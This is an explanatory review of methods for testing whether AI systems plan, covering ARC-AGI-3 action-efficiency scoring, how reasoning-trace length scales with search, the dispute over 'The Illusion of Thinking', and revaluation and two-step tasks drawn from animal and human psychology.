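Departing from a plan isn't evidence against planning if the agent has learned something new. A household agent that expects a mug in the cupboard and finds it empty should change its plan. A departure is harder to explain in a fully visible Blocksworld problem, where nothing unexpected happens. Still, the declared plans seem to have had little influence. With DeepSeek-V4, writing a plan first raised success on the household tasks only from 44% to 48%. To test whether a plan guides an agent's actions, a tester could replace it with a different plan that also works and see whether the agent follows the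 new one.

Oota and colleagues also built programs that enforced four ways of planning. With the program they call "search", DeepSeek-V4's success on the household tasks rose to 92%. However, this program carries out several candidate plans in the environment and picks the best result, so the model gets several attempts. The program closest to advance planning makes the model write a complete plan and follow it without revision. With that program, the model solved 56% of the tasks.

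Repeated attempts could also entirely account for another of Oota and colleagues' results, the apparent benefit of matching the planning method to the task. Gemma-4 would have solved 78% of the household tasks with the best of the other three planning methods chosen for each task in hindsight. It solved 81% when the researchers retried just one of those three, a method that divides tasks into subgoals.

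The results also show that repeated attempts were not independent. Gemma-4 solved 60% of the household tasks in a single run with this method. Three independent attempts would have raised that to 94%, but it reached only 81%, so it must have failed repeatedly on some tasks.

### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

A system cannot start some tasks with a complete plan because it first has to discover the rules. The foundation's latest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of such tasks, which are small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten members of the public tried each game, and that the foundation kept only those that at least two people completed.

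The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the median person who finished a level took h actions and the system took a, the system's score for the level is (h/a)². A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The paper's formula and text are inconsistent on whether the maximum score for one level is 132% or 115%, but the total for a game cannot exceed 100%.

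Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. A system that finishes only the first three levels, at the human pace, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. One that takes twice as many actions on those levels scores 10%.

Exploring the game counts as taking actions, but thinking, tool calls and retries inside the model do not. The score therefore penalises trial and error in the game but not internal search.

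### Scores in 2026

Scores depend heavily on the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations.

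The table below lists results on the semi-private games, which the foundation reserves for testing commercial models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the score for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the software project Strands Agents cites the official score for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at the March launch) | Official launch test | 0.50% |
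| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to "none" | Provider Adapter | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW points out that these scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%, from the Standard harness. OpenAI had already shown how much memory matters in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations raised its scores. Astra is the same model in both harnesses, so its lower score in the Standard one is a poor guide to whether it can plan. It may have worked out the rules of a game and then failed to keep the right notes.

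Developers have reported scores close to 100% with their own harnesses. Strands Agents, for example, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. The foundation doesn't verify such claims, and it never puts results from the public games on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier and developers can study them in advance.

Systems that must run offline on a single graphics processor score much lower. The November preprint *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the benchmark's competition, where the first milestone winner had scored 1.21.

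### What action efficiency can show

A score close to 100% on hidden games is strong evidence against trial and error in the game. The foundation aimed to build levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A low or middling score is weaker evidence. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best AI system on a 2025 preview of the benchmark, a network that used reinforcement learning, scored 12.58%.

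Action efficiency cannot distinguish guided planning from blind search, because a system can search its own model of the game without taking any actions. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, predict the guards' movements, and check its predictions against what happened. Astra clearly used a model of its actions' consequences, but its action count would be the same whether the programs guided their search or tried every route.

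Memory can also produce a perfect score. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human games, without any planning. Keeping the test games private prevents such replay, but developers could still train a system on many similar games.

The notes Astra kept during play are more direct evidence of planning than its action count. In one game, they listed which moving parts to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. But ARC Prize chose these examples and doesn't say how often Astra followed the steps as written.

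A low efficiency score is hard to interpret because the action count combines exploring with carrying out a plan. Suppose the median person finishes a level in ten actions. A system that spends ten actions learning the rules and then plays ten perfect moves scores 25%, the same as one that wanders to the exit in 20 actions.

A system may also misread the grid. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when the grid was a table of numbers. It solved the level in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in six with a description of the layout and the ability to write code. On a harder level, it failed with pictures alone but succeeded in six actions when told what each object did.

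Banwait concludes that perception limits these scores more than planning does, but the comparison on the opening level was a single trial, and explaining the objects gives the model the rules of the game as well as helping it see. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view of perception, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game with a specially built harness. But that harness may have helped the model make sense of the grid, so the result doesn't settle the question.

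A tester can reduce this ambiguity by separating exploration from execution. The system first plays until it can correctly predict what each action does. The tester then gives it a new layout with the same rules, asks for the complete sequence of actions, and scores that sequence as a first attempt.

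## Detecting search in the system's reasoning

A first-attempt score counts only the answers a system submits. Before submitting one, a language model may write thousands of words in which it proposes routes and drops those that fail. In the seven-room maze, the model might reason its way through room 2 to the dead end in room 4, go back and try room 5, and only then reach the exit through room 6. A tester who sees only the submitted answer, "3, 6, 7", records a correct first attempt.

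This is still planning, because the model never acted on the routes it rejected. But the model may have searched blindly, which works only on small problems. To find out, a tester can measure how fast the reasoning grows as problems get harder and examine what it contains.

### How the cost of search grows

Suppose each state offers three actions and the only solution takes eight steps. There are 3 possible first steps, 9 two-step sequences, and 3⁸ = 6,561 eight-step sequences. A blind searcher that tries the eight-step sequences in random order will find the solution about halfway through on average, but the work still triples with each step added to the solution.

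Searching from both ends involves far fewer sequences. The searcher lists the 3⁴ = 81 ways to take four steps forward from the start and the 81 ways to take four steps back from the goal, 162 sequences in all, then looks for a state where a forward sequence meets a backward one. The method works only if the searcher knows exactly what the goal state is and can run actions in reverse. The figure of 162 also assumes that three actions lead into each state and three lead out.

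A planner with a perfect heuristic would compare three options at each of the eight steps, or 24 in all. A system that recalls the answer or follows a fixed routine would write out only eight actions. The table shows how much work each method takes for b choices per step and d steps.

| Method | Cost | 3 choices, 8 steps | 3 choices, 10 steps | 6 choices, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind search from the start | bᵈ | 6,561 | 59,049 | 1,679,616 |
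| Blind search from both ends | 2 × b^(d/2) | 162 | 486 | 2,592 |
| Perfectly guided search | b × d | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| Recall or fixed routine | d | 8 | 10 | 8 |

The last two columns each change one thing, and a tester should do the same. Many puzzles change both at once. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies search using Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each step combines two numbers with one of four operations, so four numbers allow 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences. A fifth number adds a step and increases the choices at the start, which raises the total to 46,080.

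In a maze, the tester can add rooms along the route to make it longer, or add side corridors to give more choices in each room. The side corridors have to branch as deeply as the main route, because a searcher can quickly rule out a one-room dead end. In Blocksworld, spare blocks on the table add possible actions without lengthening the plan.

The tester then counts the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) in each trace and fits a line to the logarithm of the count:

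log(tokens) = a + k × d

Each extra step multiplies the length of the reasoning by eᵏ. With three choices per step, this factor should be about 3 for blind search from the start, about 1.7 (the square root of 3) for search from both ends, and close to 1 for well-guided search. In a second fit, the tester holds the number of steps at eight and plots log(tokens) against log(b). The slope should be about 8 for blind search, 4 for search from both ends, and 1 or less for the other methods.

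Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens on four-step problems, 6,000 on six-step problems and 18,000 on eight-step problems. The length of its reasoning triples with every two added steps, which is a factor of about 1.7 per step. The model may be searching from both ends, or it may be searching forward with a heuristic that removes about four options in ten. Both methods would produce the same growth, so only the trace could distinguish them.

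Several things can distort the fit:

- Longer plans take more text to write even without search. Mazes with a single corridor and no choices show how much, and the tester can subtract that amount.
- A searcher that remembers where it has been pays for each distinct state only once. If many routes lead to the same few rooms, even blind search will look cheap.
- Traces from failed problems may stop early, and the hard problems that a model does solve may be the ones where it was lucky. The fit should therefore use the range in which the model solves nearly everything.
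- A flat curve could come from guided search, a routine, retrieval, or search inside the network that never appears as text. For a network that writes no text, a tester can check whether extra computing steps help, as they do for one Sokoban network.

An output limit can also make blind search look like a sudden loss of ability. At ten tokens per action, writing out all 6,561 eight-step sequences would take more than 500,000 tokens. A model searching blindly with a limit of 64,000 tokens would solve every six-step problem, but only 42% of seven-step problems and 12% of eight-step ones.

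### What to count in a reasoning trace

Gandhi and colleagues proposed a vocabulary for describing search in text, which includes the current state, the goal, the choice of what to explore next, backtracking, and checks for whether the goal has been reached. Testers can adapt it into a coding scheme:

| Event | What counts | Example from the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The model considers a move and states where it leads | "Room 2 leads to room 4" |
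| Dead end | The model rejects a candidate because it cannot reach the goal | "Room 4 has no other exits" |
| Backtrack | The model returns to an earlier state and takes up another option | "Back to room 1, try room 3" |
| Repeated state | The model examines a state again without new information | It works through room 2 a second time |
| Goal check | The model compares a state with the goal | "Room 7 has the exit" |

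A simulator should check each entry, since a model may reject a room that leads to the exit. To find out whether the search is guided, the tester can count how often the first option the model examines is on a shortest route. If only one of three options is on a shortest route, a blind search will examine it first about a third of the time. The room numbers should be random, so that working through them in order gives no advantage.

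The state a model backtracks to is also informative. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, argue that the best target is the latest point from which the problem can still be solved, because going back a single step may not escape a hopeless branch and going back too far discards useful progress. They trained a small model on both failed and successful branches, using a task in which it saw only the moves available from its current position. Its success rate was 72.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on correct solutions. The same method produced a 13-point gain on Blocksworld. Models can evidently learn backtracking from examples, so a trace full of it may reflect training in how to search, regardless of how good the model's heuristic is.

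A model can repeat a sentence without returning to an earlier state in a search. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reproduces a trace in which a model has to solve a puzzle with 18 disks, moving each disk a number of times set by the Fibonacci sequence. The model writes that the task may be impossible, rejects that idea, and then repeatedly writes the same sentence about "missing a key insight". The task is in fact impossible, because the first two Fibonacci numbers are both 1 and only the largest disk can get to its place in a single move. A tester who counted tokens would record a lot of reasoning here, but the model examines no new candidates while it repeats itself.

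### Stream of Search and later traces

Gandhi and colleagues' experiment is a useful reference case because they knew their model had learned from search. They used 12 simple search programs to generate 500,000 Countdown traces, including mistakes and backtracking, and trained a 250-million-parameter network on them from scratch. Only about 57% of the traces reached the target. They trained a second network on the shortest correct solutions to the same problems.

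The network trained on search solved 51.27% of new problems and the other network solved 25.73%, although the search-trained network's training data contained far fewer correct solutions. The search-trained network also had to predict the result of each step itself, whereas the search programs could look it up. The network made about two arithmetic errors per trace, so its world model was usable but imperfect.

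Gandhi and colleagues measured how closely the network resembled each program by dividing the number of states that both visited by the number of states in the longer trace. If a model visits five rooms of the maze and a blind search visits the same five and two more, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71. The network's overlap with the programs ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, so it was not simply copying one of them. After further training that rewarded correct answers, versions of the network solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

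Gandhi and colleagues wrote the states and backtracks into these orderly traces, but not the heuristic or the reasons for skipping an option. A tester who reads such a trace can see which states the network examined, but has to infer from their order whether anything guided the search.

The free prose of later reasoning models is harder to code. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) extracted every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed in its traces on four kinds of puzzle and ran each through a simulator. On moderately hard puzzles, wrong solutions came first and correct ones mostly later, as one would expect from search. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then proposed wrong ones, whereas a searcher with a reliable goal check would have stopped at the correct one. The researchers prompted the model to write out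 the full list of moves whenever it explored a solution, which made the candidates easier to find but may have changed how the model worked.

### Whether the trace shows the real computation

A trace is evidence of how a model reached its answer only if the text affects that answer. A network can do much of its computation without writing anything, as the chess program did, and a model that has already reached an answer could still write a plausible account of comparing alternatives. Shojaee and colleagues cite earlier findings that traces and final answers sometimes disagree.

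Huang and colleagues compared the written answers of several sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 with the information in their internal activity. They gave the models planning questions with proposed answers and asked whether each answer was valid. The models' judgements were right 50% of the time. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict validity from the models' internal activity, and it was right 66% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong. This mismatch was most common on questions about what a single action changes in a given state, where the probe was right 88% of the time.

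The network therefore contained information about the right answer that didn't reach the output. The model may not have used that information, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can pick up information that plays no part in the model's choices. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a poor trace as a full record of what the network represents.

A tester can check directly whether the written trace matters. One way is to ask the model to answer without a trace. If it does just as well, it did not need the written search. Another way is to use a maze with two equally short routes. The tester replaces a trace that settles on one route with a trace that settles on the other, then lets the model continue to its answer. If the model still gives the original route, the trace had little influence.

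Some companies do not release full reasoning traces. Shojaee and colleagues chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 for this part of their work because OpenAI hid its models' traces. They could still count the reasoning tokens that o3-mini used, so outsiders can measure growth in token use even when they cannot read the text.

### A long solution that needs no search

A plan with a thousand correct steps can take little search to find, as the Tower of Hanoi shows. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

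To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine onto it. If L(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then L(n) = 2 × L(n − 1) + 1, which gives L(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, or 1,023 moves for ten disks.

A simple rule gives every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. When the move's number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counted from the right, shows which disk to move, counting up from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. The smallest disk travels round the pegs in the same direction each time, and any other disk has only one legal place to go. A system that knows this rule can solve the puzzle at any size without comparing alternative moves.

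The puzzle can also mislead a tester who relies on token counts. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the text doubles too, and a plot of tokens against disks looks like exponential search. If the tester plots tokens against moves instead, a system that follows the rule will produce a straight line.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapses on puzzles beyond a certain size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and others on the Tower of Hanoi, Blocksworld and two other puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point of collapse, even though most were well below their token limits. Giving the models the solution method made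 little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the models were running into output limits. Some had stopped partway with a remark about not making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

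The output limit cannot explain most of the failures. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits into 64,000 tokens, and he concedes that the collapse comes well before that. He suggests that models choose to stop early, which would not explain wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255. The program is not good evidence of planning either, because Tower of Hanoi programs are so common that a model could retrieve one.

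Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs, yet Shojaee and colleagues originally counted failures on those cases against the models. They have since dropped those cases. They note that the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and suggest that larger examples are rare on the web. That would be consistent with retrieval, but they didn't have the training data to check.

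Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times for each setting. To work around the output limit, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally but without making progress. A tester would code these back-and-forth moves as repeated states.

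On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four people. It used the most tokens, and failed most often, with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The larger boat may be easier because two pairs can cross and one can bring the boat back, over and over. This routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs and never separates anyone from their agent. The smaller boat can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to look harder for a safe order. Here token use followed the difficulty of the choices rather than the length of the solution, which is some evidence that the model was searching.

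### Why accuracy can collapse without a change in method

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. They too found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because, they argue, real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually.

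That inference is doubtful for the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves grows so fast that accuracy can collapse even when the system's method stays the same. A system that follows the right rule but makes a mistake on 1% of moves would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles (0.99³¹), 28% of seven-disk puzzles (0.99¹²⁷) and fewer than 1% of nine-disk puzzles (0.99⁵¹¹).

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested this explanation more directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the binary rule, shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be wrong, and asked for the first part of a ten-disk solution. The models only had to apply the rule, but their accuracy still fell steeply as the number of moves grew.

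Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out the relevant parts of its text. The errors build up as the text gets longer, and an answer goes wrong when they pass a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of ways to go wrong. If q is 2, the accuracy over c moves is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. If the error rate per move were constant and accuracy were also 63% at 100 moves, accuracy would fall much more gradually, from about 80% at 50 moves to 40% at 200. The formula fitted the Tower of Hanoi results and most of the other tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. A good fit doesn't prove that attention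 is the cause, but the experiment shows that these models can fail on long solutions even when they don't need to search or plan.

Success is no more informative. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system built around language models that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. This is impressively reliable, but the same short rule covers every move.

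If testers do use such puzzles, they should separate choosing a move from keeping track of the state. *LEAD* (2026) does this by supplying the best strategy and asking the model to write both the next move and the resulting state at every step. A wrong state after a correct move is an error in tracking the state. For detecting search, puzzles with short solutions and many tempting alternatives are more useful than puzzles with long solutions.

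### Checking steps and finding what is reachable

To search well, a system has to work out what each action does and cover the states the actions can lead to. Huang and colleagues identified roughly these two abilities in July 2026, and found that only the first clearly improved with larger models and longer reasoning. They used 1,040 questions from the benchmark ACPBench-Hard, 130 of each of eight types.

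In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is the model's level on an ability, b is how much of that ability the question requires, and σ converts the difference into a probability. If a model has a 90% chance of getting the first part right and a 20% chance of getting the second part right, it answers correctly 18% of the time. Raising the first chance to 99% raises the total only to about 20%. A version with four abilities predicted new answers slightly better, so two abilities is the simplest good description rather than a firm count.

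Huang and colleagues also tried to make the models search explicitly by giving them files in which to list the states still to explore, the states already visited, the dead ends and the candidate answers, much as a search program would. The files did not improve overall accuracy over ordinary written reasoning for seven of the eight models that could use them.

Further experiments with Qwen3.5-27B help explain why. The model could evidently use the results of a search but could not reliably carry one out. On questions about which states are reachable, it scored 56.9% with ordinary reasoning. When it had to write a program to list the states, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the programs described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states. When given a complete and correct list, it scored 70.0%. With a misleading list, it scored well below what it did with no list.

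Results also depend on the form of the question. On the hardest type, which asks for an action that can never become possible, models that wrote out their reasoning were right 63% of the time when answering yes or no, but about 3% of the time when they had to produce the action themselves. Part of the gap comes from guessing, which would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Even so, a system has less searching to do when a planning test supplies the candidate actions.

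The strongest commercial systems may not share this weakness, since the analysis covered only smaller, open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about as many competition tasks as a classical planner. That would be hard without a way to tell which states are reachable, although several of the tasks suited a learned routine.

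## Changing the goal or the map after learning

A revaluation test can show something about how a subject chooses even when the subject writes no reasoning, as is the case with rats and many AI systems. The tester lets the subject learn a task and then changes part of it. As in the seven-room maze, a subject that works out consequences should change its earlier choices at once, while one that has stored only how much reward each choice brought should carry on as before. The Blocksworld test with altered rules was different because the system received the new rule and the problem together, so it had no earlier choice to revise.

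### Devalued food and blocked paths

Psychologists first ran these tests on animals. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the standard design, outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson pioneered with rats in the early 1980s. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and another lever for pellets of a second flavour. Away from the levers, the experimenter then pairs one flavour with illness. When the animal returns to the levers, it should prefer the lever for the other flavour if it expects a particular pellet from each. If it has only learned that pressing a lever brings food, it should treat the two levers alike.

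No pellets arrive during the final test, because even an animal without foresight could learn from their bad taste to stop pressing. The second lever is included to check whether the illness has made the animal less keen to press anything.

The result depends on how long the animal has trained. Akam and colleagues report that newly learned actions are sensitive to devaluation, but that under some conditions extensive training makes animals keep working for food they no longer want. An animal that plans at first can therefore act from habit later. A network that has played millions of games may have changed in the same way, so a failed test shows only what controls its choices now and doesn't rule out that it could plan earlier in training.

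Edward Tolman was one of the psychologists who thought that rats form maps. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes his finding that rodents that had explored a maze without any reward could quickly find the shortest route once a reward appeared. Reward could not have taught them the route, because they had received none while exploring.

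Related tests open a shortcut or block the usual path. Success after a block is easy to misread, because an animal with a stored value for each path can take its second favourite without using a map. Blocking a stretch shared by the two best paths makes the test harder to pass this way, since only a third path still leads to the food. An animal that knows the map should then take the third path without trying the second.

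### Three learners in six rooms

A small example shows what each kind of learner should do. Room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which has a reward of 10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which has a reward of 1. After learning both routes, a subject that can choose where to start picks room 1.

The tester then makes one of two changes:

- The rewards swap. Room 5 now pays 1 and room 6 pays 10.
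- The links swap. Room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5, while the rewards stay where they were.

After either change, room 2 is the better start. The subject discovers the change on trips that begin in room 3 or room 4. It doesn't visit rooms 1 and 2 again until the test, so it never experiences the new result of starting there.

A learner that stores values keeps one number for each room, the amount of reward that usually follows it. After training, the number is 10 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. The new trips change the numbers for rooms 3 and 4 but not for the starting rooms, so the learner still picks room 1. Lind's learner would fail in the same way.

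The learner could go on failing for a long time. With a learning rate of 0.1, its value for room 1 after n more visits is 1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never drops below it. If the learner always picks the room with the higher value, it will never switch. It has to try room 2 occasionally to detect the change.

A more capable learner stores where each room leads in the long run. This is the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines as a table M. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to room s′ that the learner expects after starting in room s, with later visits counting for less. If r(s′) is the reward in room s′, the value of starting in s is

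V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′)

The sum runs over all the rooms. If later visits count in full, the row for room 1 has a 1 for rooms 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the others. The row for room 2 has a 1 for rooms 2, 4 and 6.

When the rewards swap, the learner puts the new rewards into the formula and gets V(1) = 1 and V(2) = 10, so it switches to room 2. *Reward Bases* explains that storing the table makes it trivial to recompute values after any change in reward. But when the links swap, a step out of room 3 updates only the row for room 3. The row for room 1 still predicts a visit to room 5, so V(1) stays at 10 and the learner wrongly picks room 1.

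A planner stores which room follows each room and the reward in each, and combines these single steps when it has to choose. After the links swap, it calculates that the path 1, 3, 6 gives a reward of 1 and the path 2, 4, 5 gives a reward of 10, so it starts in room 2.

With only two starting rooms, though, a system could pass both tests by switching its choice of room whenever anything changes. The tester can catch this by swapping the rewards and swapping the links at the same time, which makes room 1 the better start again.

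| Learner | Rewards swapped | Links swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Room 1 (wrong) | Room 1 (wrong) | Room 1 (right, by luck) |
| Successor representation | Room 2 (right) | Room 1 (wrong) | Room 2 (wrong) |
| Planner | Room 2 (right) | Room 2 (right) | Room 1 (right) |
| Switches after any change | Room 2 (right) | Room 2 (right) | Room 2 (wrong) |

Passing the reward test is good evidence that a learner isn't relying on stored values, but it isn't good evidence that the learner plans. A learner can pass if it knows where each route ends, even if it can't work out a new route. The link test is more demanding.

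A learner can also pass both tests without calculating anything when it chooses. Between the change and the test, it might simulate trips from rooms 1 and 2 in its model and use them to update its stored values. It would then only have to look up the answer. This still counts as planning as defined here, because a model of consequences determines the choice before the learner acts. To find out when the calculation happens, a tester can vary the time between the change and the test.

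### What people do

People can plan, so their results show how a planner might perform. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* outlines a version of the six-room test for people. Participants see two three-image sequences, each followed by a reward. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they say which of the two starting images they prefer.

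In a 2017 experiment of this kind, researchers analysed data from 58 people who each played 20 games: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped links and four with no change. The researchers showed people the changed part until they had picked the better middle image three times or had seen 20 images. This made people less likely to fail the final question simply because they had missed the change.

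People's preferences shifted after both reward swaps and link swaps, and much more than in games with no change. The shift was significantly larger after reward swaps than after link swaps. People took longest to answer after link swaps.

None of the three pure learners would do this. A learner that relies on stored values would not shift in either case, a planner would shift equally in both, and a learner with only the successor representation would not shift after a link swap. A blend of planning and the successor representation fitted the results well. The slower answers are also consistent with people doing extra calculation when their stored predictions were out of date.

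People might instead only plan, but learn new links more slowly than new rewards. A second experiment, in which 88 people moved through the rooms of a castle, included a condition that tested this. Each middle room had two usable exits, and people had learned which was better. A large reward then appeared behind the exit they had been ignoring. The links had not changed, so slow learning of links should not have mattered. But anyone who had stored where the route usually ended would still predict the old ending.

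People found adjusting to a new reward behind the ignored exit about as hard as adjusting to a change in the available routes. The odds that they would switch to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a reward swap as after a change of routes, and about 1.9 times as high as after the new reward behind the ignored exit. These results make slow learning of links a less likely explanation, though researchers still consider it. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a similar task, and one of its simulated learners was a planner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links.

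An AI system that sometimes fails to revise a choice after a link in the map changes may still be able to plan, if people often fail at this too. The gap between its scores on goal changes and map changes is more informative than either score alone, because a gap suggests that the system relies on stored predictions about where routes end.

### The two-step task

Each game of a revaluation test gives only one answer, and the subject soon learns to expect a change. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that in effect repeats the test on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A usually leads to place a and option B to place b, but 30% of the time each leads to the other place. The person then makes a second choice, which may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly,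 so the person always has something new to learn.

The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose a person picks A, lands in b, which usually follows B, and wins. A learner that relies on stored values becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before the reward. A planner concludes that b is better than it thought and becomes more likely to pick B, since B usually leads there.

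If both places had a value of 0.5 and the win raises b to 0.6, the planner's value for A is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and its value for B is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. It becomes more likely to switch to B, even though A has just led to a reward. The sign of planning is that a win makes the system more likely to repeat its first choice after a common transition but more likely to change it after a rare one.

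Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found signs of both planning and reliance on stored values. People tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but the kind of transition also affected whether they repeated it. In a model that blended the two processes, the median weight was 39% for planning and 61% for stored values. Ten of the 17 people showed clear signs of planning.

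Many later studies used the task to measure planning, but Akam and colleagues found two problems. The first is that planning earns almost no extra reward. In their simulations, the planner won on 55.7% of trials and a simple learner of stored values on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found in simulations that planning does not improve performance on the original task. A subject that could plan would therefore gain little by doing so, and training a system only to maximise reward would do little to encourage planning.

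Akam and colleagues then simulated a simpler version with larger differences between good and bad choices. Planning did help there, with wins on 64.9% of trials compared with 59.4% for the simple learner. However, the simple learner now also showed the planning signature in the standard analysis, even though it had not used the transitions at all. Its values before each trial were correlated with what happened next, because a learner that strongly prefers one option is usually right, and right choices lead more often to a win after a common transition. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed this false signature.

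The other problem is harder to correct, because some strategies produce the signature without looking ahead. Akam and colleagues built one learner that uses the last result as a cue and learns four fixed responses: after a win in a, choose A; after a win in b, choose B; after a loss in a, choose B; after a loss in b, choose A. If it picks A, lands in b and wins, it picks B next, just as the planner would. But it does so out of habit, without consulting any model of where A and B lead.

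A more sophisticated learner uses many past results to estimate which place is currently better, and has one fixed response for each case. It won about as often as the planner. Long training gives a subject many chances to discover such rules.

A detailed analysis can sometimes expose these imitations. Only the previous trial influences the learner with four responses, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish the second imitator from a planner by checking which simulated learner best predicted its choices, but this works only if the researcher thought to include that imitator among the simulations.

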